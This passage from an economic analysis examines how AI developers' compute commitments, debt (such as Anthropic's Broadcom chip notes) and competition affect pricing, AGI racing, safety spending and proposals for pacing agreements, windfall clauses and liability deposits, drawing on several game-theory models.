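The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers were responding to quality as well as price. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also expects to fall behind its rivals unless it can use its models to improve their successors, which makes research computing still more valuable.

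Plentiful capacity does not guarantee an early release either. Google, which designs its own chips and owns its data centres, delayed a Gemini launch in the summer because of performance problems, according to a Bloomberg report that Big Technology listed. There is little sign that one company's fast schedule has persuaded others to slow down. The three July releases were probably not responses to each other, since they must have been in development for months, but their developers had continued despite earlier releases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

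### How debt changes competition

Borrowing to pay for early capacity may itself change how a developer competes. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), James Brander and Tracy Lewis argued that debt makes firms bolder, for example in expanding output.

| Plan | Profit if demand is strong ($ million) | Profit if demand is weak | Average | Owners' average after repaying $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
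| Cautious | 100 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Bold | 140 | 20 | 80 | 35 |

Without debt, the owners prefer the cautious plan. If the firm owes $70 million, the owners receive nothing under either plan when demand is weak, so they consider only the strong case and choose the bold plan. The lenders bear the loss when demand is weak.

Lenders can foresee this, so they will lend only the $45 million they expect to get back on average. The owners then have $45 million now and expect $35 million later, which is $5 million less than they would have had without borrowing. Borrowing benefits them only if it changes the rival's behaviour. If the rival sees the debt, expects bold behaviour and cuts back, the bold plan might earn $160 million in the strong case. The owners' total would then rise to $90 million, and the debt would have the same effect as the top dog's factory. But if both firms borrow, both are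 committed to being bold, and both can end up worse off.

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein (1990) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*. In their model, lenders cannot verify how much the borrower earned, so they enforce repayment by threatening to refuse the next loan. This gives rivals a reason to make the borrower fail. Suppose a start-up has a 70% chance of repaying its first loan, and a rival can lower that to 40% by spending $10 million on price cuts. If the start-up loses its funding and closes, the rival gains $60 million. The 30-point drop is therefore worth $18 million to the rival, which is more than the price cuts cost.

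If the lender promised to renew the loan in half the cases where the start-up failed to repay, the price cuts would be worth only $9 million to the rival, and it would not make them. But the start-up would then have less reason to repay, so the lender has to weigh deterring price cuts against encouraging repayment.

Judith Chevalier tested both ideas on American supermarket chains that had gone through leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers pay for a company mostly with debt that the company must repay. *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (1995) found that when a chain announced a buyout, its local competitors' share prices rose, and that competitors were more likely to open or expand stores in its cities. Investors evidently expected the indebted chain to compete less fiercely. A companion study that year found that prices rose after a buyout in cities where the chain's rivals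 were also heavily in debt. Prices fell in cities where the rivals had little debt and controlled much of the market, and the indebted chains tended to leave those cities. This pattern fits Bolton and Scharfstein better than Brander and Lewis, but the chains that took on debt may have differed from other chains in ways that also affected competition.

### Anthropic's notes to Broadcom

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom has features of both theories. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). UA.News reported that a Breach Period follows if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into Anthropic shares at 85%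 of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion.

Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After three years, $10 billion of notes would have grown to about $13.1 billion at 9% and $14.7 billion at 13%. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion during a breach, the higher rate would cost it an extra $1.7 billion in the first year, about 2.5% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

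The revenue conditions could lead Anthropic to charge lower prices even if it never came near bankruptcy. Suppose the developer that sells to 60 customers at $3 still pays $1.50 a unit for compute, and its lender penalises it if revenue falls below $200. At $2.50 it would have 80 customers and exactly $200 of revenue, but its profit would fall from $90 to $80. It should cut its price if missing the target would cost it more than $10. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reported, and Anthropic blacked out those targets in the public filing.

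Under Bolton and Scharfstein's model, a rival could use the agreement against Anthropic. OpenAI could cut its prices to push Anthropic below its revenue conditions, but the resulting higher interest would do little damage. A default would be more serious. According to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, Anthropic warned that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay them.

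For now, Anthropic has too much money for predatory pricing to work against it. At the end of June it had only $6.2 billion of current debt (The Business Times, *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*, 2026), a small fraction of its cash. A rival would have to keep its prices low for years while paying for its own data centres. The threat would become more realistic after late 2027, when Anthropic's yearly payments for computing rise well above its current revenue. Even then, Google would be unlikely to try this, since it owns Anthropic shares and rents computing to it.

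Bolton and Scharfstein's model depends on lenders lacking information about the borrower, as some of Anthropic's potential lenders did before its share sale. Anthropic refused to give detailed figures to some lenders considering $4.6 billion of debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, and several of them declined to lend, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly results, so lenders can rely less on the threat to cut off its funding.

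Brander and Lewis's effect is also weak so far. Anthropic's owners have a strong reason to care about bad outcomes because their company is worth roughly $1 trillion or more. Anthropic's long leases resemble debt, which could lead a company to ignore the weak case, but Amodei's policy is to plan around a low-growth scenario. Anthropic also did not expect to issue any Broadcom notes before its share sale, and a company with that much cash has little reason to borrow at 9%.

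### Which choices fit the top-dog pattern

A top dog's early investment makes later aggression profitable, and its rivals then back off.

| Choice in 2026 | Did capacity already paid for make it pay? | Did rivals back off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's doubled usage limits | Probably | Anthropic had already tightened its limits for lack of chips |
| Meta's low launch price | Plausibly | No |
| OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna | Partly at most, given efficiency gains and cheap rivals | No |
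| Anthropic's cheaper Opus models | No, since it was short of chips | No |
| Free access to Claude | No, since it displaced paid use | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's frequent releases | No, since research displaced sales | No |

OpenAI's usage limits come closest to a case where one developer's offer made a rival retreat, but Anthropic retreated before OpenAI made its offer. In the rest of the market, developers mostly answered lower prices with lower prices, which makes prices strategic complements. A developer that cared mainly about its rivals' prices would then have kept its cost-cutting quiet to avoid provoking price cuts, which is known as the "puppy dog" strategy. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) instead advertised that Sol beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding index at less than half the cost. OpenAI was apparently more concerned with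 winning customers than with avoiding a price war.

The pattern could change in 2027. Anthropic has warned investors that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Idle chips, fixed costs and lenders monitoring its revenue would then each make a price cut more attractive.

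## Effects on safety testing and on agreements to slow down

A developer that uses spare chips to release its next model sooner may also test it less. If an undertested model caused a disaster, developers that had tested carefully could suffer as much as the one that hadn't.

### The value of coming second

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution equals the probability that its AI is safe.

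Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and team 1's lead lets it be up to 20 percentage points more cautious than team 2 and still win. A team's caution is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth $100 million, coming second to a safe winner is worth $50 million, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If team 1 chooses 40% caution, team 2 can overtake only by going below 20%, which would earn it just under $20 million on average. Staying behind would earn it 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. So 40% is the most caution team 1 can take without giving team 2 a reason to overtake.

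| Value of first place ($ million) | Value of second place ($ million) | Most caution team 1 can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 75 | 80% |
| 200 | 50 | 27% |

Teams are therefore less cautious when first place is more valuable. If team 1 bought enough compute to double its lead, it could raise its caution from 40% to 80%. But if team 2 bought the same amount, the lead would return to its original size and the winner would be no safer than before.

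### More resources for each developer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely.

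Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, and more dangerous if it is above that level. A simplified example with different equations has the same turning point. In it, AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, and a disaster costs every firm $50 billion. A firm that spends 30% of its resources on speed has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

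| Firms | Chance of disaster with scarce resources | Chance of disaster with plentiful resources | Each firm's average result with plentiful resources ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 33% | 37% | −10.5 |

With two firms, each expects to benefit from AGI on average, so it wants AGI soon as well as wanting to be first. Plentiful resources bring AGI soon anyway, so the firms can take more safety precautions. With eight firms, each is so unlikely to win that AGI is bad for it on average. A firm that goes slowly can delay the danger for a long time if resources are scarce, but if they are plentiful, its rivals will reach AGI soon regardless, so it gains little by holding back.

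The eight firms still race. A firm that dropped out would lose $18.4 billion on average, compared with $10.5 billion if it kept racing, because it would still face the disaster but could no longer win. Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Early purchases of compute could therefore make a race between two or three developers safer, and a limit on compute could make it more dangerous. The critical number of developers depends on how bad the disaster would be. In the example, it falls from four to three if a disaster costs each firm $100 billion. Nobody knows whether today's half-dozen leading developers are above or below the critical number.

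Polborn (2025) found that extra competitors make a race less reckless, the opposite of the three economists' later joint finding. In the earlier model, all players end up at the same level of activity, which depends only on the most reckless player. Adding players probably reduces recklessness because each has a smaller chance of the prize. In the later model, firms can respond to extra competition by moving money out of safety.

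### When a disaster hits everyone equally

Tan models the decision to deploy AGI first. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to whoever deploys it, costs $30 billion, and has a 60% chance of being safe. A disaster costs each of two players $200 billion. A player who deploys first loses $50 billion on average, while one who lets the rival go first loses $80 billion, because that player faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of gaining the $100 billion.

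If the disaster cost each player $2 trillion, the leader would lose $770 billion and the follower $800 billion, so going first would still be better by $30 billion. Because the disaster costs both the same, making it worse doesn't change that difference or discourage either of them.

In this example, each player will go first once AGI is worth more than $50 billion, which is the $30 billion cost divided by the 60% chance of success. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth $183 billion. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region", and it widens as the size of the disaster increases.

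In the model, only the cost of deploying still holds a developer back, and buying capacity in advance weakens that restraint. If a developer has already spent $20 billion of the $30 billion on chips it cannot resell, it has only $10 billion left to pay, and the threshold drops from $50 billion to about $17 billion.

A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a stronger reason to go first. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first is worth an extra $20 billion if a disaster would cost $200 billion, and $200 billion if it would cost $2 trillion. The developers most worried about disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

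The result depends on the rival going ahead if the player does not. If neither deployed, both would end up with zero, which is better than losing $50 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, the winner gets $100 billion, and a state that races always beats one that pauses.

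| One state's average result ($ billion) | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 100: pause | 50 | −15 |
| Disaster costs 100: race | 70 | 27.5 |
| Disaster costs 400: pause | 50 | −60 |
| Disaster costs 400: race | 25 | −17.5 |

In Tan's model, a side whose rival races is $42.5 billion better off racing too, whatever a disaster would cost. If the rival pauses, pausing is better once the cost of a disaster exceeds about $233 billion. Above that threshold, both sides pausing is stable, but so is both sides racing, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

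*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise rejects the view that racing is always in a player's interest, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Tan objects that a similar model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas AI developers are already in one. But a developer can still stop racing if it expects its rival to notice and do the same.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

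In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. Developing it also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

A firm keeps going as long as progress raises its profits faster than it exposes them to disaster. In one of the paper's examples, if we read the rates as annual, progress raises profit by 30% a year, and taking business from an equally advanced rival adds another 50%. The risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year, reaching 80% after about three and a half years. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that if it stops then, its rival will stop too.

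A bounded race can still be very dangerous. With these numbers, the chance of a disaster within those three and a half years is 78%. If the firms had nothing to gain from taking each other's business, they would stop after one year, and the chance of a disaster would be 22%.

Slow detection makes it costly to stop first. Suppose each firm is worth $100 billion if both stop now and $60 billion if neither ever does. A firm that stops first loses $5 billion for each month before its rival notices and stops too, so stopping first pays only if the rival notices within eight months. If detection is slower than that, both can go on racing until there is a disaster. If extra chips let the rival pull ahead twice as fast, the limit falls to four months. The more compute developers have bought in advance, the sooner they need to detect a stop for stopping first to pay.

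The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop at once or keep racing, and when it is high, an endless race becomes very unlikely. At moderate levels of trust, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can sometimes do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first.

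Roussel and colleagues point out that in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing too much about rivals' progress makes a disaster more likely. Teams in that model choose their level of caution once and cannot react to each other, so they can use the information only to judge how much caution they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm can reward a rival for stopping by stopping too.

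### Hidden leads

Firms can slow down without stopping. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses its speed and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means developing technology no faster than safety research advances.

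Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 60% and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety work advances at half that speed. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety work gains an extra half-year of progress each year. If both race, each firm's profit grows by an extra 20 percentage points a year, so both firms prefer this to both pacing when the yearly risk of disaster is below 20%. Above 20%, they would rather both pace, but until the risk reaches 30%, a firm whose rival races still has a reason to race, because its own extra half-year of progress is worth 30 points. Above 30%, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

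When the yearly risk in the example is between 20% and 30%, the fear of setting off a race can keep firms in an agreement, as long as cheating is discovered quickly. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build a lead its rival cannot see. With a yearly risk of 22% and firms discounting future profits at 50% a year, the agreement survives only if each firm's new models become visible within about nine months. At a risk of 21%, the limit is about four months.

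Spare compute lets a firm that cheats on an agreement to slow down build a bigger lead before anyone notices, but it also lets the other firm race in return, which makes cheating less attractive. Rivals can see a new data centre much more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons for racing. Developers want the commercial prize for arriving early, and each ignores the risk it imposes on the others. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable during a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field.

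| Three labs | Share of compute on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each lab counts the full risk of its own research | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise joint profit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If we remove the competition for the prize first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If we first make each lab count its full risk, competition accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of its risk will take bigger gambles for the same prize.

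These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and starting from 25% instead lowers the average to 44%. Gan also chose the effect of a head start on a lab's odds so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows only how much competition would have to matter to developers to explain a race that fast, not how much it matters to real ones.

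### What developers and players do

Gan assumes that each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and Anthropic's share seems to be similar. In a sample week, safety took 6% of Anthropic's research compute and 12% of its AI-driven research. Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of its compute, so safety would be about 4% of the total. But one week is a small sample, and the figures don't show how much compute Anthropic would use for safety if it had no rivals.

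A higher safety share would reduce the risk less if labs kept racing. When Gan raised every lab's share from 5% to 25%, racing labs took compute from customers and used it for capability research, which rose from 50% to 75% of total compute. The chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With the same 25% share and a common rule on speed, it was 4%.

Anthropic has also delayed a training run. A developer that is short of compute can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, so it may lose less from a delay than it seems. The delay is some evidence that developers do not always set their schedules in response to competition, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

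*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han that lets researchers watch people race under controlled conditions. Two players act as AI companies. In each round, a player chooses safe development and moves forward 1 step, or chooses unsafe development, which pays more and moves it 1.5 steps. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front wins 100 points, but may then lose everything. The chance of this loss rises with the player's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

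When the maximum risk is 90%, a player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent for nine rounds collects 121.6 points but keeps about 12 on average, while two safe players would get 59 each. A theoretical model predicts that players will always choose unsafe development when the maximum is 10%, but will start safe and then copy their opponent when it is 90%. In the experiment with people, the researchers found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions. Participants' unsafe choices were linked to what their opponent had just done, whether the participants were ahead or behind, and how they had started.

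Pham and colleagues then gave the game to seven AI models. The models followed very different strategies, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose unsafe development. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the game's description could change their choices. Their play is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real race.

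The results for people fit the idea that players respond more to their rivals than to the size of the danger. But only a winner can suffer the setback in this game, so it can't test Tan's argument, which depends on the disaster also hitting those who held back.

### Slowing down with capacity already paid for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and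 government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic's position is that it will not slow down alone. At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slowdown if everyone joined, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*).

Compute already on order would offset part of a pause. In Gan's model, a lab's compute doubles every six months even while it pauses capability research, so after three months it has 41% more. By Gan's formula, a three-month pause at the start of takeoff would delay the end by only about five weeks, and one in month 15 would delay it by about 11 weeks. Safety research would continue during the pause, but most of the danger comes near the end, and by then safety research would have gained only those extra weeks. Labs would find it harder to make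 up for a limit on the compute used for capability research than for a pause of fixed length.

Waiting would not reduce the bill for chips. Anthropic's first-year commitments work out to about $17 billion for an average 90 days of compute. If every developer waited, those short of compute could use the chips to serve customers they now turn away. A developer that waited alone would risk losing customers to newer models. If compute became plentiful, even a shared wait would hurt developers, because they would all be trying to sell spare capacity at once.

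In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two would cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when all three follow the rule. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals respond to a credible promise to go slowly by slowing down too. In Tan's model, a player that holds back changes nothing, because its rival deploys anyway.

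If rivals do answer restraint with restraint, speed is a strategic complement, and a developer that wants a slower race should follow the "puppy dog" strategy of visibly investing less. Large compute orders weaken a promise to slow down. Anthropic's contracts don't oblige it to train new models, but they let it speed up again at short notice.

Evaluators inside the labs could help by showing whether a developer was keeping to the agreement. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, quick detection makes it safe for a firm to slow down, so the evaluators might matter more than the exact length of the wait. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, also provides for outside auditors. But it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing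 the race.

Critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. A rule holding every developer to the same pace would preserve the leader's advantage, and a slower race would give each model longer to earn money before a better one replaced it. Gan notes that agreements between competitors also raise antitrust concerns, and distinguishes standards on safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output.

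### Sharing the prize

Governments or developers could also reduce the advantage of winning over coming second. In Tan's model, if the loser received half the value of AGI, neither player would hurry to go first. A smaller share could be enough to stop them from going too early. In the earlier example, where a disaster costs each player $200 billion, the loser would need about 42%, or about 49% if the disaster cost $2 trillion.

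Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Its effect on safety depends on who receives the money. If the winner in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race had to give half its prize to charity and second place was worth nothing, team 1 could still be at most 20% cautious, because its rival would still have nothing to lose by overtaking it. If that half went to the loser instead, both teams would receive the same prize and have no reason to be less cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same kind of race, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's win to a disaster if coming first is not a great advantage.

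A player that expects half the prize without paying to develop AGI may also prefer to leave the development to its rival, so a generous share could delay AGI even when it is safe. Tan regards this delay as a useful margin of error, since nobody knows the true risk. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals might not honour its promise to share. Lenders might object too, since profits promised to rivals could not be used to repay loans.

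### Making developers liable

Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. A disaster would harm both developers whichever went first, so the prospect of one does not affect a developer's choice between going first and letting its rival do so. The deposit would affect that choice, because only the developer that went first would lose it. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice what a disaster would cost one developer, or $400 billion in the example. Each developer would then wait until AGI was worth about $317 billion, the level that is best for the two together.

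The calculation assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, the developer would lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, even if the AGI were safe. Since the loss would be certain instead of 40% likely, a deposit of $160 billion would have the same effect.

Even that is more than Anthropic held in cash and available credit at the end of September 2026. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could pay the full amount for a global disaster. A smaller deposit would still help. In the example, a $40 billion deposit would raise the level at which a player goes first from $50 billion to about $117 billion. But a developer that expected total dominance might pay any deposit, and the scheme would work only if the certificate reliably separated safe systems from unsafe ones.

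A deposit would also be easier for Alphabet to afford than for Anthropic, and hardest for a start-up. It could reduce the number of developers in the race, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think would make the race safer, but it would do so by raising smaller rivals' costs.
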